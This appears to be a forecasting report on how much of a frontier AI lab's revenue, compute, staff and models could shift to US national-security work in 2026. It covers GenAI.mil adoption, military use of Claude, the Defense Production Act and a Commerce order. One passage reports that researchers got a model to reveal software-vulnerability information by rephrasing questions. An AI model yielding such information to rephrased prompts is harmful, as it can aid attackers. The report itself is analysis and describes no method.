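GenAI.mil gained most of its users in its first eight weeks. Michael said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By 2 February the platform had reached 1.1 million unique users, according to a Pentagon official cited in PubKGroup's *Five Out of Six Military Branches Have Elevated GenAI.mil*. The platform took another three months to add the next 200,000.

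Growth then picked up again. Department of War (2026) put the total number of GenAI.mil users above 1.6 million in late June, and Kelley (2026) reported nearly 1.7 million on 2 July. The table gives the average number of new users per day in each period, based on rounded totals.

| Period | Reported users | Average rise per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December to 2 February | 0 to 1.1 million | 20,000 |
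| 2 February to 1 May | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 2,300 |
| 1 May to 2 July | 1.3 to 1.7 million | 6,500 |
| 2 July to 1 September | 1.7 million, unchanged | About zero |
| 1 to 24 September | 1.7 million to more than 2 million | At least 13,000 |

The last two rows are rough, because the final row compares a cumulative total with one week's users and the 1.7 million figure may have been out of date by 1 September. Still, growth was clearly uneven, and the fast periods followed decisions by leadership. Hegseth told everyone to log in at the launch, and ChatGPT and Grok became available on 31 August.

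Some of this growth probably came from people switching from other tools. By early February, five of the six armed services had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. On 26 June, the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto the platform. A soldier who switched from an older Army tool counts as a new GenAI.mil user, even though the switch doesn't increase the military's total use of AI.

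Michael's figure of 1.5 million people using AI "every day" in June was a cumulative count, as the number of prompts confirms. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a Pentagon post reporting more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by 22 May. That is about 44 prompts per user since the launch, or 0.4 per working day, which matches the middle value in the earlier estimate of computing power.

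The 57 million figure also allows a rough check on whether use sped up after 22 May. In late June the Pentagon still described the total as "tens of millions", so it should have been below 100 million. That leaves at most 43 million prompts for the five weeks after 22 May, or about 1.2 million a day, which is roughly 3.5 times the earlier average of 350,000. This check would fail if the June announcement simply reused the May wording, which is quite possible because much of the surrounding sentence is identical.

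The Pentagon has about 3.5 million people, according to Michael, so GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users are already 57% of them, and that number can grow by at most 75%. Any large increase in GenAI.mil's share of the labs' computing power would have to come from heavier use per person, especially through agents.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the break with Anthropic. The US military used frontier models in the war. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions. The BBC's sources said that the department used Claude for intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and that users considered it critical for sorting very large amounts of information.

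The most detailed public account of that work comes from the same BBC reporting. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of that reporting, Claude and other large language models helped identify possible targets from the satellite images and drone footage in Maven. The software also helped prepare one-page reports for senior officers. These descriptions come mostly from anonymous sources, but they fit what was already known about how Maven works.

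It is unknown how much the war increased this use. No official has published a count of prompts, tokens or users on the classified networks, before or after the attack. The BBC's sources described continued use of Claude and wider use of OpenAI's tools "in recent months" in some military departments, but neither description includes a number. More drone footage and more intercepted messages would plausibly mean more requests, but the Pentagon was replacing its main model at the same time, so even good monthly usage data would mix the two effects.

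The public record of OpenAI's main Pentagon agreement shows no rise in spending in the first month of the war either. But Anthropic was supplying Claude at nominal cost, and the war was using up the budgets that usually pay for military commands' AI software, so flat spending is weak evidence about use.

GenAI.mil's user count is similarly weak evidence. It grew by only about 200,000 from four weeks before the war to two months into it, so office staff did not rush to the platform. But people who plan strikes work on classified systems, which this count doesn't cover. The most useful single record would be a monthly count of the requests that Maven sent to language models from January to April 2026, because it would cover the start of the war before much of the replacement had happened.

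### The order against Fable 5

The Commerce Department changed access to frontier models in less than a day. On Friday 12 June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Fable 5 had been released about three days earlier.

A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, apparently prompted the order. According to press accounts that Roytburg summarises, Amazon researchers found that rephrasing a question could get Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and they took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones. That weekend the company sent senior technical staff to Washington, and dozens of security executives signed a letter against the restriction. The models were available again on 1 July,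 19 days after the order.

The order moved no work to the military, but it could have raised the share by shrinking D, since Anthropic's commercial customers lost a product. Any such effect would have been very small, because the older Claude models stayed on sale and few businesses could have come to depend on a model within three days.

The order matters more as evidence about speed. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in hours because it controlled its own commercial service. Removing Claude from the Pentagon took more than 200 days because each system first needed a working replacement. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who studies military AI at Georgetown, told the BBC the delay shows that these tools are "not just plug and play". The government can therefore take a model away from the public much faster than it can build that model into its own work. It also has further legal powers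 over the labs that it has not yet used.

### Two older comparisons

The fastest large shift of American production to defence came in the Second World War. According to the Office of Management and Budget's historical tables, national defence spending rose from 1.7% of US output in fiscal 1940 to about 37% in fiscal 1944. In dollars, it rose nearly fiftyfold, from $1.7 billion to $79 billion. The share of output grew fastest between fiscal 1941 and fiscal 1943, from about 5.5% to about 36%.

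Defence's share of output had already tripled by June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. This shows that a government can start shifting production to defence before it is fighting. Total output also roughly doubled in dollars over the four years, which let defence take a much larger share without an equal cut in civilian production. The labs' computing power has been growing much faster than that, so they too could take on more military work without turning away many civilian customers.

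The comparison is limited. Car factories turned to tanks and aircraft because the armed forces wanted as many as industry could build, and nothing suggests that the Pentagon wants a third of the world's chatbot output. The wartime figure is best read as the speed a rich country can reach when demand is almost unlimited, and the Iran war came nowhere near that.

The military share of American integrated circuit sales moved in the opposite direction. These chips, which put many components on one piece of silicon, were at first too expensive for almost anyone except the military and the space programme. John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry, *International Diffusion of Technology*, puts the military share at 100% in 1962, 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968. The figures seem to count NASA, a large early buyer for Apollo, as part of the military market.

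Total chip sales rose from $4 million to $312 million over those six years, so military purchases rose from $4 million to about $115 million even as the military's share fell by almost two-thirds. This happened because the average price of a chip dropped from $50 to a little over $2 and civilian buyers arrived in large numbers.

The military was never the only customer for frontier models, so the starting point differs, but the arithmetic is the same. Anthropic's revenue should be roughly 130 times as large in 2026 as in 2024, so a defence customer would have to raise its spending about 130-fold over those two years to keep its share of that revenue.

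## Projecting the shares in a crisis

If a lab's national-security work grows by a factor *a* over some period and the whole lab grows by a factor *b*, the new share is the old one multiplied by *a* / *b*. The share changes only if the two grow at different rates, so a lab whose defence sales and total revenue both double keeps the same share.

Because Anthropic is growing so fast, defence customers would have to increase their spending sharply just to keep a steady share of its revenue. That revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, from the Turkish business magazine Ekonomist, puts the rise over a year at 1,127%, a little more than twelvefold. If defence customers provided 0.5% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or about $7 million,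 they would have had to pay about $85 million a quarter to keep that share a year later. That is about $340 million a year, more than the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement.

If the national-security share of the company's activity rises from 0.5% to 5% while the company triples in size, its national-security activity has to grow thirtyfold. Doing that in a year takes growth of about 33% every month. American defence spending took four years to grow nearly fiftyfold in the Second World War.

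One complication is that *b* depends partly on *a*, since the company's total includes its defence sales. Someone who forecasts the rest of the business separately, as growing by a factor *c*, should use this version, where S is the old share:

new share = *a*S / (*a*S + *c*(1 − S))

If S is 0.5%, *a* is 30 and the rest of the business doubles, the new share is 7.0%. Treating the doubling as the growth of the whole company would give 7.5%. The difference hardly matters for shares below 1%.

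### Starting values

The scenarios below follow a hypothetical lab of roughly Anthropic's size that still sells to the Pentagon. It has $50 billion in annual revenue, 5,300 staff, 20 model versions and 600,000 H100-equivalents for inference. The starting shares come from the combined estimate for late 2026, and the growth factors are assumptions.

| Measure | Starting share | Size of the whole after 1, 6 and 12 months |
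|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.5% | 1.1, 1.7 and 3 times today's |
| Computing power for inference | 0.007% | 1.1, 1.7 and 3 times today's |
| Staff | 1% | 1.1, 1.6 and 2.7 times today's |
| Model versions | 5% (1 of 20) | 21, 25 and 30 versions |

Tripling in a year is a guess between two plausible paths. Anthropic's revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. Four more quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7, and four at 20% would roughly double it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand is close to saturation, while Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The staff figure is based on Anthropic's headcount, which grew by about 170% in the year to September, and the number of versions grows by ten a year, as Anthropic's has recently.

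### Buying more under existing contracts

The government's simplest response to a crisis is to use more of what it already buys, which requires no new law. Officials send more requests, commands order more licences, and the Pentagon spends closer to its contract ceilings.

Use can rise much faster than spending. An analyst with access to a model can send ten times as many requests tomorrow, and the lab may earn nothing extra if it offers a discount or charges a flat fee. In the table, computing use is therefore assumed to grow threefold in a month and thirtyfold in a year, mostly through agents, while revenue grows only fourfold in a year.

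| Measure | Growth in national-security work after 1, 6 and 12 months (assumed) | Share after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.2, 2 and 4 times | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Computing power | 3, 10 and 30 times | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Staff | 1, 1.5 and 3 times | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Model versions | 1, 2 and 3 versions | 5% | 8% | 10% |

A fourfold rise would take the lab's national-security revenue from $250 million to $1 billion a year but barely change its share. That rise would require higher contract ceilings. If the Pentagon spent the unused $198 million of its 2025 agreement within the year and made no other new purchases, national-security revenue would grow only 1.8-fold, and its share would fall to 0.3%.

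The computing figures are the least certain because they start from the least certain estimate. If classified use already took 0.7% of the lab's inference capacity, the top of the broad range, every result in that row would be a hundred times higher, and the share would reach 7% after a year. Civilian customers might then notice slower service.

### How the Defense Production Act works

The government can also compel a company to serve it first. The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, gives the president broad powers over private industry. The law once had seven parts, but four of them, including the power to requisition property, lapsed in 1953 (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Congressional Research Service). The most important surviving part is Title I, which contains two powers.

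Under the priority power, a government agency can place a "rated" order, which the company must fill before its ordinary ones. If a lab had enough chips for 1,000 requests a second and 1,200 arrived, the government's requests would go through and some civilian ones would wait. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that agencies use this power routinely, including for software and IT services.

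The allocation power goes much further, letting the president divide up "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence and require a capable company to accept a contract. In the Korean War the government used this power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Presidents have hardly used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

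On its face, Title I covers AI, since running a model for a customer is a service and a data centre is a facility. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* concluded that the Act could apply substantially to AI. The government has already used a milder part of the Act on the labs. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used Title VII, which lets the government collect information, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The Trump administration rescinded that order.

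The government could aim an order at a cloud company instead of a lab, which would affect the shares differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, probably in December. If the Pentagon took a tenth of those chips for its own software, it would not gain the right to run Claude on them. Anthropic's national-security work would stay the same while its total computing shrank, so the national-security share of its computing would rise.

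Some orders under the Act would also fall outside N. The legal definition of national defence, which the Virginia Department of Emergency Management quotes in a white paper, includes energy production, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. A priority order for a model that helps power companies find flaws in their software would fit this definition, but the users would be civilians.

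The Act needs regular renewal. Its main powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026, but The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that a stopgap funding law extended the government's expiring defence-production authorities. That law runs to 11 December. A lapse might not last. After the Act expired in October 1990, Congress renewed it ten months later and backdated the renewal to the day of expiry.

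### The threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to use the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, an Associated Press explainer by Grantham-Philips, reports that officials also threatened to cancel the contract and label the company a supply-chain risk. Some experts told the AP that using the Act this way would be unprecedented.

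The threat was about terms of use. In January, Hegseth had directed that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, which conflicted with the limits in Anthropic's contract. According to a repost by Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's prospectus confirms the outline of this account, and the department suggested it could invoke the Act to force the company to drop its limits.

The Pentagon apparently never issued such an order. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. That label is hard to reconcile with a threat to compel the company's help because, as Rozenshtein points out, the government can't easily argue that a product is both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

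### Could the government win in court?

Whether a lab could resist an order depends on what the order demands. It would have little ground to resist an order for faster access to a model it already sells on its usual terms.

An order for the same model without the contractual limits is harder to judge. The government could argue that the product is identical, since the weights don't change, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The Act's regulations let a company refuse a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act and AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of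 the allocation power slightly favours the government.

An order to retrain the model to refuse less would be the most legally doubtful, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that if Congress had wanted companies to make products they don't normally supply, it should have said so clearly. Some agencies have read the law more broadly. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from vague wording, and recently struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs on that ground.

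The government could also reply that retraining counts as a service, because the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. In 2016 a judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, but the government was relying on an older, vaguer law that gave it no explicit power to compel production. Anthropic could still argue that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech, a question the courts have not settled.

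These disputes would slow an order but might not stop it. Since disobedience can be a crime, a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block the order temporarily, which the court might do within days. The September ruling on the supply-chain designation suggests that at least some judges would hesitate to interfere with the military in wartime. The government might not need to go to court, because a credible threat can change a company's terms. A threat didn't change Anthropic's terms, but other labs accepted "lawful operational use" in the May agreements, and nobody outside those talks knows whether the threat influenced them.

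### What the Act could do to the shares

The power to put government requests first is the easiest to defend in court, but it would probably change the shares least. It matters only if the government has many requests in the queue. On the central estimate, Pentagon and intelligence users take 0.007% of the lab's inference capacity, so moving all their requests to the front would delay almost nobody.

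The table therefore assumes that the government uses priority orders in the first month and its allocation power later, reserving 1% of the lab's inference capacity by month six and 5% by month twelve. It also assumes that the government pays the lab's normal prices.

| Measure | Growth in national-security work after 1, 6 and 12 months (assumed) | Share after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
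|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.5, 6 and 30 times | 0.7% | 1.8% | 5% |
| Computing power | 10 times, then the reserved amounts | 0.06% | 1% | 5% |
| Staff | 1, 3 and 10 times | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Model versions | 1, 3 and 5 versions | 5% | 12% | 17% |

Reserving 5% after a year would raise national-security computing power more than 2,000-fold. An increase that large would have to come from an order, or from software that reads intercepted material automatically, because no plausible growth in office use could produce it.

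The revenue share depends heavily on price. By then the lab would have 1.8 million H100-equivalents for inference, and 5% of them is 90,000. At normal prices the government would pay $7.5 billion a year for these chips, or 5% of revenue. At the 2025 cloud rate of about $1.50 per chip-hour, it would pay only $1.2 billion, or about 0.8% of revenue. The revenue share for the same chips could therefore differ about sixfold, depending on terms the public might never see.

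If agencies kept those 90,000 chips busy only a tenth of the time, the reserved 5% would do about 0.5% of the lab's work.

### An order that covers a class of models

The government could also place a class of models under national-security rules, whoever uses them. For example, an order might require a licence, a security check on each customer, or government approval for every release above some level of capability. This would change the legal status of part of the labs' ordinary business without immediately changing their customers or computers.

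The closest precedent is the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department lifted on 30 June, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis (Harris and Cho, 2026). Biden's reporting rules similarly imposed duties on the labs in the name of national defence without the government buying anything.

In this scenario, the order covers the lab's five strongest models and its existing government version. Every later model is stronger, so the order covers those too. The covered models bring in 40% of revenue at first, and more as customers move to newer versions. All these figures are assumptions.

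| Measure | Share by customer | Share by legal status after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.5% throughout | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Computing power | 0.007% throughout | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Staff | 1% throughout | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model versions | 5%, falling to 3% | 33% | 44% | 53% |

The first column assumes that national-security sales grow as fast as the company. The staff figure counts people who work directly on the covered models. A quarter is only a guess, but an order like June's could apply to a lab's foreign employees as well as its customers.

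Legal status needs a separate line in any estimate. A bank engineer who uses a licensed model is still a commercial customer, and counting her in N would suddenly make the lab look like a defence contractor. A regulator would still care about the legal-status share, because it indicates how much of the lab's business depends on rules that security officials write and can change with little public debate.

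A fixed capability threshold would also cover more over time. In the example, the order covers six of 20 versions at first, and a year later it covers more than half, although nobody has amended it. Raising the threshold as models improve would prevent that.

An order that withdraws models from the public would also raise the share by customer, because it shrinks the denominator. If the lab lost the 40% of its revenue that came from covered models, *b* would be 0.6, and the share would rise from 0.5% to about 0.8% even with no new defence sales. The real effect would be smaller, since many customers would switch to the lab's older models.

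### What would slow the growth

Classified work needs its own chips. Based on Epoch's estimate of how much power Amazon's chips use, the 90,000 H100-equivalents in the Defense Production Act scenario would need about 120 megawatts. That is less than a tenth of the 1.3 gigawatts Amazon plans for government customers, but Amazon did not plan to start building until 2026, and several labs would share the capacity. The 1% reserved after six months would need about 14 megawatts, which is much easier to find. Unclassified work doesn't face this limit because a lab can redirect chips it already uses.

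Title III of the Act can help with construction by letting the government offer loans, promise to buy output and install equipment in private plants. President Trump used the Act's financing powers for oil production on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The same tools could in principle pay for classified data centres, though these would still take time to build.

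**Security approval.** A model can reach a government network within days if its route already has approval, as Fable 5.1 did on Amazon's government cloud, but a new route takes months. El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude* (2026), which draws on the BBC's reporting, attributes the Pentagon's missed deadline for removing Claude to how closely Claude was built into Maven. Officials could accept more risk in an emergency, but the Pentagon was at war with Iran during the six-month phase-out and still ran late, so a crisis on that scale doesn't seem to make integration quick.

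Under the Defense Production Act scenario, the lab's national-security staff grow from about 53 people to 530 in a year. Engineers with security clearances are scarce, so labs would probably rely on cleared staff at Palantir and other contractors, who would not appear in the labs' headcounts. The national-security share of staff would then rise more slowly than the amount of national-security work.

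The government still has to pay for priority orders, and Title I doesn't supply the funds. The stopgap law keeps most spending at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December. Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, reports that it also blocks new defence production starts, so extending an existing contract is much easier than beginning a large programme. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists full-year budgets, another stopgap into early 2027 and a mixture of the two as the likely outcomes, and a partial shutdown as possible. The $7.5 billion in the Defense Production Act scenario is more than four times the most that the fiscal 2027 request could plausibly send to all frontier labs combined. Congress would have to approve it separately, as it often does in a war.

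A lab can resist by refusing work, going to court or holding back a product. Emil Michael complained on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. His description is broader than the two exceptions the company has defended in public, and he has an interest in making the terms sound unreasonable. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which would be enough to fund a long dispute.

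If one lab resists, its own share falls, but the industry's share falls much less because the Pentagon can take the work to a competitor. The effect on the industry's share would be larger if the lab that refused had the strongest model. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of what it loses by excluding Anthropic. They also warn that labs may stop setting safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for doing so. If that happened, lab resistance would no longer limit the share.

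The supply of money and classified chips limits the revenue and computing power scenarios, so their 5% results are closer to a ceiling than a forecast. The legal status scenario has almost no such limit, because the Commerce Department can issue an order in a day.

### Early signs

| Sign | What it would suggest | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon obligates far more than $2 million under a 2025 agreement | More buying under existing contracts | It raises the ceiling but commits no money |
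| A cloud company opens a classified region and states its capacity | Room for much more classified inference | The company announces planned capacity |
| The Commerce Department overrides a lab's right to refuse a rated order | Compulsion under the Act | The president uses the Act for oil or munitions |
| Labs advertise several times as many jobs that need a clearance | Growth in staff within months | One lab's list changes by two or three jobs |
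| A lab gives a new model to agencies and withholds it from the public | A widening gap in access | The lab delays the release for everyone |
| The government restricts a model by capability | A jump in the legal-status share | A lab restricts its own model |

Presidential use of the Act is a poor signal by itself because it has become common. Besides the oil decision, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* covers a June memorandum on munitions. An order that named computing services or AI models would be a stronger signal, as would a renewal of the Act in which Congress added AI to its definitions.

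A withheld release is harder to interpret, since the lab may not explain it. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that after the June order OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. From outside, a lab that delayed a model for that reason would look the same as a lab that had reserved it for an intelligence agency. Evidence that an agency was using the model would distinguish the two cases.

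The signs would also appear at different speeds. Users notice within hours when a model disappears. The Pentagon's daily notices reveal a large contract within days, unless it is classified, and job listings change over weeks. Company accounts take longer but are harder to misrepresent. Anthropic, listed since 19 November 2026, will have to report its results every quarter, so a rise in government sales above the 1% given in its prospectus could eventually appear in those reports.
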